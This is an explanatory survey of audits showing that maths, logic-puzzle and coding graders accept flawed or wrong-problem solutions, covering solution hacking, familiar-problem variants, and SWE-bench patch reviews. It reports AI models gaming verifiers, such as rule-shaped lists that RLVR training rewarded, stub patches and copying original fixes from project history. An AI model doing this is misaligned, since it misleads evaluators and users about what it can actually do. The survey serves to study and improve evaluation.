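*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) audited newer models on hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems for "solution hacking", defined as reaching the right answer by search, guesswork or another shortcut instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. The audit flagged between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers, depending on the model, with 21.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 11.0% for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The rate again rose with difficulty, from 2.2% on common mathematics problems to 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

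An AI judge flagged the suspected hacks in this study. To check the judge, 21 experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions, with one expert per solution. The judge found 61% of the hacks the experts identified. Ren and colleagues conclude that their reported rates are lower bounds, but that doesn't follow, because the judge also flagged clean solutions. Their published figures imply that about a third of its flags were wrong and that it flagged roughly 17% of the solutions the experts had called clean, which is more than Kimi K3's entire reported rate. The team deliberately included many suspicious solutions in the 300, so the judge's error rates there can't be applied unchanged to ordinary output, and the true rates could be higher or lower than the reported ones.

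Their definition also covers solutions that most mathematicians would accept. In one problem, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, looked for primes nearby and multiplied them until the product matched. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because it avoids the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one prime factorization, so a matching product proves the answer is right. This solution is sound under the labels in the previous section.

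The checker in the same study was unusually loose, since it accepted numerical answers within 5% of the reference. That tolerance may suit a physics measurement, but in a counting problem it accepts every off-by-one error when the correct answer is 20 or more.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument*, the physics audit described earlier, found errors in 15.6% of the correct-answer solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for the answer.

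### How much of this is missing rigour?

Most of these problems require only an answer, not a proof. A contestant who spots a pattern, trusts it and writes down the right number gets full marks, so it may seem harsh to fault a model for doing the same. Mang and colleagues told their model to reason step by step and box its final answer, but didn't ask for a proof. The objection is weaker against Guo and colleagues, who prompted for complete reasoning, and weakest on the IMO problems, because human contestants at the IMO have to prove their answers. On those problems, a checker that stores only the final answer tests an easier task than the contest set.

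Some of the flagged gaps are very small. One challenge-set question describes a triangle of numbers with 1s at the ends of each row, where every other entry is one more than the sum of the two above it. It asks for the last digit of the sum of row 2023. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet found that a quantity *U* had the same value for rows 1 and 21 and concluded that it was periodic. The annotators faulted them for not proving this. If *U* is the last digit of the row's sum, the proof takes only a sentence or two. The sum of row *n* is twice the previous row's sum plus *n* − 2, so its last digit depends only on the previous sum's last digit and the last digit of *n*. At row 21, the last digits of the sum and of *n* both match those at row 1, so the sequence repeats from there.

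Other flags concern errors that did not contribute to the answer. Guo and colleagues print a solution to a problem about weekly passwords that uses a correct recurrence to reach the right probability, 61/243. The model then checks its result with a general formula, but it gets a sign wrong in the formula and drops a minus sign in the arithmetic. The two errors cancel, so the check agrees. They describe this as reaching the correct answer through a "doubly-flawed process", although the model had already found the answer before it made either error.

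The six patterns roughly show how far the objection applies. Neglected preconditions and inductive overgeneralisation account for 55 of the 131 cases (42%) and are mostly missing rigour. Adding all the unverified assumptions brings the total to 73 (56%). Another 15 are real mistakes that happened not to affect the answer. The remaining 43 (33%) are numerical coincidences and miracle steps, where adding an explanation wouldn't help because the method is wrong or absent. If the 152 flawed passes had the same mix, about 50 of the model's 403 accepted solutions (12%) would have these more serious flaws.

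Ren and colleagues tested the objection more directly. On a set of hard mathematics problems, they instructed a model to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if it couldn't give a valid derivation. If the model had known the derivations but left them out, this should have turned many flawed passes into sound ones. Instead, reported accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the share of problems with a correct answer and no flagged shortcut fell from 41.2% to 35.2%. The model abstained on 27.3% of the problems. It may have given up on some that it could have solved, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had only been leaving out derivations it knew.

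The physics audit suggests the opposite. Missing rigour can't explain the 15.6% of solutions it found flawed, because its rules didn't count an omitted proof as an error. Yet almost none of those errors affected the answer. So, at least in physics, strong models can produce many flawed solutions but very few lucky answers.

Even so, missing rigour matters to anyone who uses a passing grade to predict how the model will do on other problems. In one of the olympiad solutions, the model looks for whole numbers *n* that make (2ⁿ − 1)(3ⁿ − 1) a perfect square. It tries *n* from 0 to 6, looks briefly at 8 and 10, and concludes that 0 is the only one. The answer is correct, but the same method would have missed a solution at *n* = 50.

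### Solutions that answered a different question

A solution can be rigorous and still solve the wrong problem. Wang and colleagues give a clear example. The problem defines *n*$ as a power tower of *n*! copies of *n*! and asks for the last digit of 4$. Since 4! is 24, the tower has twenty-four 24s. The model used a tower of four 24s instead, reasoned correctly that 24 raised to any even power ends in 6, and answered 6, which is also the correct answer for the full tower.

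The intended tower also ends in 6, because any tower of two or more 24s is 24 raised to an even power. The collision probability for this misreading is therefore 1. The misreading also meets the editing test from the previous section, because the solution would have been right if the problem had asked for *n* copies instead of *n*! copies.

Special cases are harder to classify. In one problem from Guo and colleagues, a function *f* has *f*(0) = 1008 and satisfies two inequalities for every *x*:

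*f*(*x* + 4) − *f*(*x*) ≤ 2(*x* + 1)

*f*(*x* + 12) − *f*(*x*) ≥ 6(*x* + 5)

The problem is to find *f*(2016)/2016. The model assumes that *f* is quadratic, finds the only quadratic that fits, and gets 504, which is correct. A general argument takes two lines. Applying the first inequality three times shows that *f*(*x* + 12) − *f*(*x*) is at most 6(*x* + 5), and the second inequality gives the same expression as a lower bound. Both inequalities must therefore be equalities, and going from 0 to 2016 in steps of 4 gives the value.

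The model's solution omits this argument. If the problem had said "a quadratic function", the solution would have been complete, so by the editing test it is a wrong-problem pass. A contestant could still defend the solution, because the question implies that every such function gives the same value, and anyone who trusts the question needs only one example to find that value.

In another of the printed solutions, the model has to find how large the largest root of a fifth-degree polynomial can be. It assumes that the other four roots are equal and gets the right answer, 4. It then claims that "discriminant analysis" rules out anything larger, but doesn't carry out that analysis. This solution fits better under flawed reasoning, because it asserts that the special case settles the general one. The annotators put both solutions in the category "solution by guess", which makes up 34.1% of the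 flawed reasoning in the dataset.

The label can depend on a few words in the solution. An example in *PRIME* asks for the area of a circle of radius 2. The response computes 2π × 2 = 4π, which is the circumference, but the area has the same numerical value at that radius. The response presents 2π*r* as the formula for the area, so it used the wrong formula for the right quantity, which is flawed reasoning. If it had included only the calculation, a reader couldn't have told whether the formula was misremembered or the question was misread.

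The problem text can also be at fault. A challenge-set question says that the corners *D*, *E*, *C* and *F* of two rectangles lie on a line, and asks for the length *CE*. The annotators faulted all four models for overlooking other possible orders of the points. With the rectangles on opposite sides of the line, *CE* is 104 in the order given but 294 in the order *E*, *F*, *D*, *C*. But if the author meant the points to lie in the order listed, the models answered the intended question and only left out an assumption that the author hadn't stated either.

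The audits' categories don't match any of these distinctions. Wang and colleagues group misread problems with misunderstood theorems, and they put solutions that assume conditions the problem never stated under logical errors, their largest category. In the six patterns, special cases fall under unverified assumptions, and a solution that computes the wrong quantity could fall under numerical coincidence, along with the cancelled sixes.

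Those two patterns cover 40 of the 131 cases. If all 40 were wrong-problem passes, and the 152 flawed passes had the same mix, about 46 of the 403 accepted solutions (11%) would have answered a different question. The real share is probably well below that, because both patterns include ordinary bad reasoning about the right question. It could still exceed 11%, though, since a miracle step can also hide a misreading.

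For newer models, the best clue comes from Ren and colleagues, who count silently replacing a problem with a simpler one among their "other shortcuts". That category makes up 6.7% of the hacks in mathematics, 18.7% in physics and 14.5% in chemistry. The judge flagged 26% of all GPT-5.5's mathematics answers, both right and wrong. If 6.7% of those flags were substitutions, about 2% of its mathematics answers would be substitutions. The judge's errors affect this estimate, which also leaves out misreadings like the tower of 24s, because they don't necessarily make a problem simpler and have no category of their own.

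## Changing the question so that a misreading changes the answer

Reading solutions is slow, and a solution can be too terse to show which problem the solver was working on. Another way to find misreadings is to change the problem so that the intended reading and the suspected misreading give different answers, then see which one the solver gives. An ordinary final-answer checker can make this comparison if it stores both answers.

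### A variant of the bookshelf problem

In the bookshelf problem, which has 7 atlases, 9 novels and 13 dictionaries, m+n is 29 even if the solver misreads "atlases" as "novels".

Changing only the numbers of books doesn't expose a misreading. With 5 atlases, 9 novels and 17 dictionaries, the correct ratio is 5/26 and the misread one is 9/22, and in both the numerator and denominator add up to 31. The variant has to change what the problem asks for. If it keeps the original books but asks for n − m, the intended reading gives 22 − 7 = 15. Misreading "atlases" as "novels" gives 20 − 9 = 11, and misreading it as "dictionaries" gives 16 − 13 = 3.

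Suppose a model attempts this variant 100 times and answers 15 in 80 attempts, 11 in 12 attempts, and something that fits no reading in the other 8. If the new last line doesn't affect how often the model misreads the first line, then it also misreads the original problem in about 12 of every 100 attempts. The checker would accept those 12 along with the 80 sound ones, so about 13% of the solutions it passes would be for the wrong problem. Someone still has to read the solutions to find out which ones.

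The same approach works for the tower of 24s, whose last digit is 6 on either reading. A variant could ask how many 24s the tower contains, which is 24 on the intended reading and 4 on the misreading.

### Familiar problems with one condition changed

Most published tests of this kind cover one kind of misreading, in which a model mistakes a new problem for a similar, well-known one. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoR-Bench, which includes 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese, mostly at elementary school level. Annotators changed a phrase in each classic puzzle so that it looked almost the same but needed a different method and had a different answer. In one original, two cars leave cities 300 km apart at 60 and 70 km/h, drive towards each other and meet after about 2.3 hours (300/130). In the variant, they drive away from each other and never meet.

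Each model attempted each problem five times, and GPT-4o graded the answers. Scores fell by an average of 52 percentage points from the originals to the variants. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86% to 23%, and OpenAI's o1 from 86% to 30%. Models did even worse on the 32 text variants that have no solution, where none scored above 15%.

A helpful reader might assume that an odd condition is a typo and deliberately answer the usual question. To test this, Yan and colleagues added an instruction telling the model that the problems were correct and that it should follow them literally. Scores still dropped by an average of 47 points, so typo correction explains only a little of the drop. They also report that o1 failed an English translation of the car problem, but this is weaker evidence because the translation says that the cars "travel in the opposite directions", which is also true of two cars approaching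 each other.

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) did something similar with harder mathematics. Their ConditionedMath set has 84 variants, 34 based on AIME problems and 50 on the hardest problems in MATH500. In one original problem, Zou and Chou run six races, Zou wins the first, and the question asks for the probability that he wins exactly five. The answer is 16/81. In the variant, they run only one race, which Zou wins, and the question asks for the probability that he wins exactly one, so the answer is 1. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, solved 73% of the original AIME problems but only 30% of the variants.

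Some of the models' working shows them replacing the given problem with a familiar one. One puzzle describes a pair of rabbits as permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A model changed this to "temporarily infertile" and solved the Fibonacci rabbit problem instead. Another puzzle states that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and a model treated the statement as a typo.

The reference answers in ConditionedMath are less reliable than the study suggests. A language model wrote the variants, a second model filtered them, and a human annotator reviewed them, but three of the six mathematics samples in the paper have faulty answers:

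- One asks when (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) equals 2 and lists x = −1 as a solution, although −1 makes the denominator zero.
- One asks for the least value of a + b where b can be any number greater than 1, so there is no least value.
- One gives 1/36 as the minimum of a fraction built from the digits 1 to 9, but (1·5·6 − 2·3·4)/(7·8·9) = 1/84 also meets the conditions and is smaller.

A checker using these answers would mark a careful solver wrong, which exaggerates the drop.

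The main scores in both studies also treat all wrong answers alike, whether the model answered the original problem or made an arithmetic slip. A wrong answer to a variant isn't a wrong-problem pass, because the grader rejects it. A model that recites the familiar solution to the original problem has answered the right question, so that isn't a wrong-problem pass either. The drop in scores from originals to variants shows how much a pass depends on the problem being the familiar one. Reciting a familiar solution produces a wrong-problem pass only when a new problem resembles a famous one and happens to have the same answer.

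### Ruling out harder variants

A model may also score lower on variants because they are harder. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) altered 400 olympiad problems, and every model tested did worse on the altered versions. But some of the edits added distractors or extra difficulty, so the drop doesn't show that models were answering the original problems.

One control is to vary how long the model thinks while keeping the problems fixed. Jang and colleagues made Qwen3-32B stop thinking after 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It then solved 51% of the AIME variants and 29% of the originals, which suggests that the variants take less work. With its full thinking time, it solved 30% of the variants and 73% of the originals. On the MATH500 problems, full thinking also raised the score on the originals, from 68% to 86%, and lowered it on the variants,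 from 42% to 31%. Greater difficulty can't explain why more thinking lowered the scores on the variants. Faulty reference answers might explain part of the drop, since more careful work could then earn fewer marks. However, OpenAI's o4-mini did somewhat better on the variants at higher effort settings.

Another control is to give the same problems to people. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which takes only counting three days to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 85% on the riddles and 51% on the altered versions. The altered versions were not harder for people, since a group of 100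 adults scored 51% on the riddles and 81% on the altered versions.

Questions that are easy for people may still be hard for a model, but the researchers had further evidence that familiarity caused the errors. To test how well each model had memorized a riddle, they gave it the first 40% of the text and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. In 91% of their errors on the altered versions, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there, though not necessarily the original riddle's trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually detected the change. All nine models ran without extended thinking, so the results may not hold when it is on.

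A third control is to alter problems that are just as hard but less well known. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn benchmark problems into small programs that generate new versions, with different numbers, names and wording, and compute the answers. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

| Benchmark | Difficulty and circulation | Originals | New versions |
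|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Easy, very widely circulated | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| Beyond-AIME | Hard, much less circulated | 58.3% | 57.3% |
| AIME 2025 | Hard, widely circulated | 79.2% | 72.1% |
| AIME 2024 | Hard, in circulation for a year longer | 84.5% | 70.3% |

If the rewriting itself made problems harder, scores on Beyond-AIME should have dropped as well. Experts also independently solved all 220 of the new AIME and Beyond-AIME items and accepted every one. The drop is therefore good evidence that models benefit from having seen particular problems. It doesn't measure misreading, though, because the new versions keep the same computation, and the bookshelf problem shows that a misreading can still give the right answer after the numbers change.

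A variant whose correct answer is the opposite of the original's tests more directly for misreading. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant chooses a door, the host opens a different, losing door, and the contestant does better by switching. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a variant in which the contestant should not switch, and several models still answered "switch". A model that mistook the variant for the original problem would give that answer, but a model guessing between the two options would also give it half the time.

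### Counting the answers a misreading predicts

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of arithmetic for simple expressions such as 123 + 10 and counts how often a model gives the answer that ordinary arithmetic predicts. One rule adds a constant to every result. If the constant is 5, the correct answer is 138, and a model that answers 133 has gone back to ordinary arithmetic. A slip such as 139 is also wrong, but it isn't counted as going back. This count is stronger evidence of misreading than a drop in score, because difficulty alone would produce a variety of wrong answers rather than one in particular.

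The count needs a baseline because about 20% of the altered questions have the same answer under both sets of rules. For example, 2 + 2 is still 4 if "+" means "multiply". This 20% is a measured collision probability, though for an artificial kind of misreading, and it depends heavily on the rule. It is 0% when the rule makes every result negative and 65% when it rotates the digits, since many rotations leave a number unchanged.

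The models had to work out each rule from up to 512 examples. With more examples, larger models such as Qwen2.5 32B went back to ordinary arithmetic less often, but still more often than the baseline. GPT-5 did much better, reaching 88% accuracy with 512 examples.

To see whether models struggled with new rules in general, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the signs with arbitrary letters, so that "5 + 4" became "5 A 4". With eight examples, Qwen2.5 72B got 96% of these questions right, compared with 29% when the familiar signs had swapped meanings. The two tasks are otherwise the same, so most of the difficulty must come from what the model already knows about the signs.

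They also checked whether models treated the strange examples as noise. On questions where ordinary arithmetic gives a wrong answer, Qwen2.5 14B used it 45% of the time when each of the 64 examples followed a different rule, but only 15% of the time when they all followed the same rule. The model was therefore responding to the shared rule, even when it failed to work out what the rule was.

Finally, a model can give an unexpected answer because it has found a different rule that also fits the examples. Accepting any such rule raised GPT-5's score by 59 points when it had only one example, but made almost no difference with 16 or more. Anyone building a variant should check for other defensible readings, because if there are two, an unexpected answer doesn't show that the solver misread the problem.

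### Running the same output on a second case

When the output is a program, a database query or a general rule, the tester can try it on a second case that the model never sees. The second case therefore can't make the question harder or easier for the model.

Researchers who trained systems to answer questions about tables faced this problem long before RLVR. The system turns a question into a small program, runs it on the table and learns from whether the result is right. Suppose the question is "Who is the highest-paid employee in Leeds?" A program that ignores Leeds and finds the highest-paid employee in the whole company will be right whenever that person works in Leeds. Researchers call such a program spurious, and its right answer is a wrong-problem pass. In *Inferring Logical Forms from Denotations* (2016), Panupong Pasupat and Percy Liang exposed spurious programs by generating fictitious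 tables and asking crowd workers for the correct answers on them. This ruled out 92% of the spurious programs. In *From Language to Programs* (2017), Kelvin Guu and colleagues made the search for programs during training more random and spread the credit more evenly among those that gave the right result, so that the system would be less likely to settle on a spurious program it had found early.

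Ruiqi Zhong, Tao Yu and Dan Klein turned the idea into a grader for SQL, the standard language for database queries, in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (2020). They made slightly altered copies of each correct query, such as one with a condition missing, and generated many random databases. They kept a small set of databases on which the altered copies gave different results from the correct query. A submitted query passes only if its result matches the correct query's result on every database in the set. In the Leeds example, one of those databases would put the highest-paid employee in another city. Stronger hidden tests for software use the same principle.

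### Rules and lists in the train puzzles

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) applied this principle to logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains, their cars, and whether each train goes east or west. The model has to write a general rule that explains the directions. In a small example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A suitable rule is "a train goes east if it has a red car".

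The usual grader applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks that every direction is right, a method the researchers call extensional verification. It also accepts the output "train0 goes east", which lists the eastbound trains and contains no rule. Some models wrote this kind of list. Others put the list in the form of a rule, such as that a train goes east if it has car0_1 or any of several other named cars.

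Their isomorphic perturbation test catches both kinds of list by changing only the names of the trains and cars. If train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, the rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions train0 no longer applies to anything. An output that passes with the old names but fails with the new ones counts as a shortcut.

These shortcuts are wrong-problem passes because the instructions ask for a rule that captures the pattern in the trains' attributes, and the output would be correct if they had asked for a list of the eastbound trains. The results below are for the 250 hardest puzzles, on which the models differed widely. The last column comes from the published figures and is approximate because the accuracies are rounded.

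| Model | Puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts | Shortcuts as a share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | Under 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 96% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | About 60% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0% |

With the usual grader, GPT-5 nano would appear to solve about three-quarters of these puzzles, well ahead of GPT-5. Shortcuts were rare on easy puzzles and more common on harder ones. Higher effort led GPT-5 mini to produce more shortcuts but also many more real rules.

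Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with RLVR take shortcuts. None of the eight models they classed as trained without it took any, including GPT-4o and the Ministral reasoning models. But the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and GPT-5 nano alone took nearly three-quarters of all the shortcuts. Two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR took none, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more RLVR training, took 13 across all 1,000 puzzles. These results fit the idea that RLVR encourages shortcuts, but it doesn't always produce them.

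A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. The only difference was that one copy was rewarded for passing with the original names and the other for passing with the new names. In the run that rewarded the original names, the scores from the two graders rose together until about step 250. The score with the original names then kept rising while the score with the new names levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale by the end. In the run that rewarded the new names, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

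The experiment shows that training with a grader that accepts lists can lead a model to write them, and that closing the loophole removes the incentive. The experiment was small, with one run per grader, one fairly small model and one type of puzzle. It also can't show whether a model "knows" it is cheating. The researchers suggest that writing lists in the form of rules may be a way of concealing the shortcut, but a model could also do this because the instructions ask for a rule.

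Renaming also fails to catch some lists. A model could write a clause for each eastbound train that describes its features instead of naming it, for example "a train with a short red car and a long blue one, or a train with three green cars". This list would pass both graders because it contains no names. To catch it, a tester would need new trains that follow the same underlying rule but have different combinations of cars.

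## Auditing code graders with stronger tests and human review

Code is easier to audit than a written solution because an auditor can run it on new inputs, but establishing what it should do with those inputs is harder. For most coding benchmarks, the only evidence of this is a short bug report and one developer's fix. Auditors have tried extra tests, AI reviewers and the projects' own maintainers, roughly in order of cost. They found that graders had passed some wrong patches (sets of edits to the code) and failed some correct ones. Only some of those wrong patches solved the wrong problem.

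### How a repository task is built

SWE-bench and similar benchmarks assemble tasks automatically from the history of open-source projects. The task text comes from an issue. The reference patch and hidden tests come from a developer's pull request to fix it, which the project's maintainers reviewed and merged.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that issues and pull requests often belong to long conversations between people, and that developers write tests to check one particular change rather than to grade other solutions. The tests may therefore depend on details that the issue never mentions. One task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is to make diagrams show the types of variables. The hidden tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the original developer chose to write. A correct solution without a function of that name fails as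 soon as the tests start.

Tests can also check too little. One task from the forum software NodeBB is to let people register with an invitation token and no email address, but the tests still supply an email address each time. A patch that accepts tokens but still requires an email address can pass, even though it omits the main request. This is a wrong-problem pass, and the collision probability for this misreading is 1.

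In a task from Flipt, a program that switches software features on and off, the tests check for the opposite of the request. The task asks for an operator called `isnotoneof`, which should return true when a value is missing from a list. One test uses the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4. Since 3 isn't in the list, the operator should return true, but the test expects false. The original developer had mistakenly made `isnotoneof` behave like `isoneof`, and the tests match that behavior. Flipt's developers later fixed the bug, but the benchmark uses the tests from before the fix.

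Both the intended and the written task are to check whether the value is missing from the list, but the test checks whether it is in the list. The test therefore rejects a correct implementation, which returns true, and accepts one that solves the wrong problem by mistakenly copying `isoneof`, which returns false.

### Comparing a patch with the reference

The easiest audit is to run tests that already exist. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break other parts of the project unnoticed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's full test suite on 877 accepted patches from three coding tools. The patches were for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that human reviewers had screened. The extra tests showed that 68 of the patches (7.8%) were wrong.

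A project's own tests still miss whatever its developers didn't think to check, so the team built PatchDiff, which looks for cases where the submitted patch and the reference patch behave differently. It first traces which functions lead to the edited code and selects up to ten of the closest. For each function, it gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It then runs each test 20 times with each patch to remove tests with inconsistent results.

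PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). On the 133 patches where the team could compare the tools, PatchDiff found differences for 56, while two ordinary test generators found none. Ordinary generators try to run as much of the code as possible, and they often failed to produce any tests for these projects.

One of the patches was for SymPy, an algebra library. With a setting called `evaluate` turned off, creating the point (1, 2) raised an error about imaginary coordinates because the check for imaginary numbers wrongly rejected every coordinate. The reference patch fixed the check, but the submitted patch skipped it whenever `evaluate` was off. Both patches allow (1, 2), so both pass the hidden tests. PatchDiff tested a point with the imaginary coordinate *i*, which the reference patch rejects and the submitted patch accepts.

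Wang, Pradel and Liu classify this patch as a regression, meaning it meets the request but breaks something else. Under the editing test described earlier, it is a wrong-problem pass, because it would have been correct if the issue had asked SymPy to skip the check. Older program-repair tools often made similar edits. The study cites Qi and colleagues, who found that most of the passing patches they examined amounted to deleting the functionality in question.

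A difference from the reference isn't always an error. The team compared 77 of the 260 patches with their references by hand and sorted the causes:

| Cause of the difference | Patches |
|---|---|
| Both patches make the same change in different ways | 36 (46.8%) |
| The submitted patch changes something extra | 21 (27.3%) |
| The two patches have no change in common | 16 (20.8%) |
| The submitted patch leaves out a change | 4 (5.2%) |

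They then judged 22 of the patches certainly wrong (28.6%, 95% Wilson interval about 20% to 40%) and 4 certainly correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the behaviour on which the patches differed.

In one undecided case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user tried to save a figure in a certain format. Both patches stop the crash, but the reference patch keeps a reloaded figure's link to its drawing surface, while the submitted patch leaves that link empty. The user didn't specify in the issue which behavior they wanted, so a reviewer couldn't settle the case by reading more carefully and would have to ask the maintainers.

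If the sample is typical, about 11% of accepted patches were certainly wrong, which raised the tools' scores by 6.4 percentage points on average. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the share would be about 31%. The uncertainty is large enough to affect rankings. Two tools were 7.2 points apart on the benchmark, but only 2.2 points apart after the team removed every patch that behaved differently from its reference.

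Only some of the 11% solved the wrong problem. Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 caused regressions, 6 were partial fixes, 3 made harmful changes unrelated to the issue, and 2 contained coding errors. The partial fixes are the most likely to have solved the wrong problem, because each handles only some of the cases in the issue. If the same proportions hold, they would make up about 2% of accepted patches.

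Even these are doubtful. One partial fix was for an error in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, that occurred when a certain setting was a fraction. The patch fixed the error for some fractions but missed other places with the same fault, so it looks more like an unfinished solution to the right problem. But the SymPy patch counts as a regression in this study, and some of the undecided patches may also have missed what the maintainers wanted, so the true share could be above or below 2%.

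PatchDiff also depends on the reference patch being right. In the Flipt task, it would flag a correct operator as suspicious but not a copy of `isoneof`.

### Reviewing the tasks themselves

An auditor can catch a faulty reference by reading the task, the tests and the reference patch together. OpenAI, which uses benchmark results in its safety decisions, did this for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It chose 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

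- 35.5% had tests that insisted on details of the implementation, like the function name in the Pylint task.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the text didn't request.
- 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% is a share of the difficult tasks and comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Nearly all the faults cause false negatives. The audit provides little evidence about wrong-problem passes, because OpenAI selected tasks that its model often failed, and tests that check too little let models pass.

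GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and the company suspected that the model had seen the missing details in training. The Django task with the `edit_only` parameter is one of them.

OpenAI then recommended *SWE-Bench Pro*, a newer benchmark with larger tasks. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too, this time using AI models for much of the work. An automatic filter checked each task's text, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running its tests and exploring the project's code, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before reading the filter's analysis.

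The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

Within this figure, the tasks whose tests cover too little of the request bear most directly on wrong-problem passes. The agent review put about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark) in this category. For about 69 tasks (9.4%), it was the label the engineers chose most often. The two reviews disagreed most on this category, so an auditor who relies on agents alone may miss many lenient tests.

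Both figures may be too low, because the other 445 tasks got no detailed review and the filter relied partly on failed attempts, which are rarer when tests are lenient. Both figures are also shares of tasks, not of passes. Suppose a model passes 585 of the 731 tasks, including all 69 with lenient tests, and a third of its solutions to those 69 leave out part of the request. Then 23 of its passes, or about 4%, are incomplete solutions. Some of those would be failed attempts at the right problem.

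### Using a model to judge each patch

Datacurve, a startup, had already audited *SWE-Bench Pro* by judging individual patches. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Datacurve picked 30 tasks at random and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, for about 900 trials. Datacurve then used an AI model to judge whether each patch solved the problem. Measured against the AI's judgments, the benchmark accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Datacurve gives the figures as 8% and 25% on its own site.

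Both percentages must be shares of all trials, because VentureBeat gives the overall error rate as 32%, or about a third, which is roughly the sum of the two. If the first were a share of wrong patches and the second a share of correct patches, the overall rate would have to lie between 8.5% and 24%.

Wrong passes were 8.5% of all trials, so they made up a larger share of the trials that passed. VentureBeat's figures imply that two Claude models passed roughly 67% and 48% of their trials. At those rates, between 13% and 18% of passes would be wrong.

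The 900 trials cover only 30 tasks, with 30 trials each, so three tasks with very lenient tests could produce the entire 8.5%. The judge may also have made mistakes, and Datacurve had a commercial reason to find fault, since it published the audit to launch a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. The same judge found error rates of 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve has published its data and the models' full attempts, so other researchers can check the verdicts.

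Some of the wrong patches contained a stub, a placeholder that does nothing, instead of the requested feature. These are wrong-problem passes, like the `fast` option that does nothing. VentureBeat doesn't report how many patches contained stubs.

It does describe a related pattern in failed attempts on DeepSWE. When a task required the same behaviour in two places, Claude models often added it only in the more obvious one. This accounted for about two-thirds of their failures from missed requirements. Those patches would have passed tests that covered only the obvious place.

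Datacurve also found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 retrieved the original fix in more than 12% of their trials, using the project's later history, which was included in the benchmark's files. A copied fix solves the intended problem, but it gives no evidence that the model could have solved it unaided.

### Asking the maintainers

Maintainers can often settle what a vague issue meant. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

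Maintainers don't always agree with past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR used this as a baseline and divided every model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and the maintainers would merge its patches on 24%. The unadjusted gap is 36 points. Dividing 24% by 0.68 gives 35%, which reduces the gap to 25 points.

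The actual averages were close to this example, with a gap of 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. They imply that the maintainers would have merged roughly 40% of the passing AI patches.

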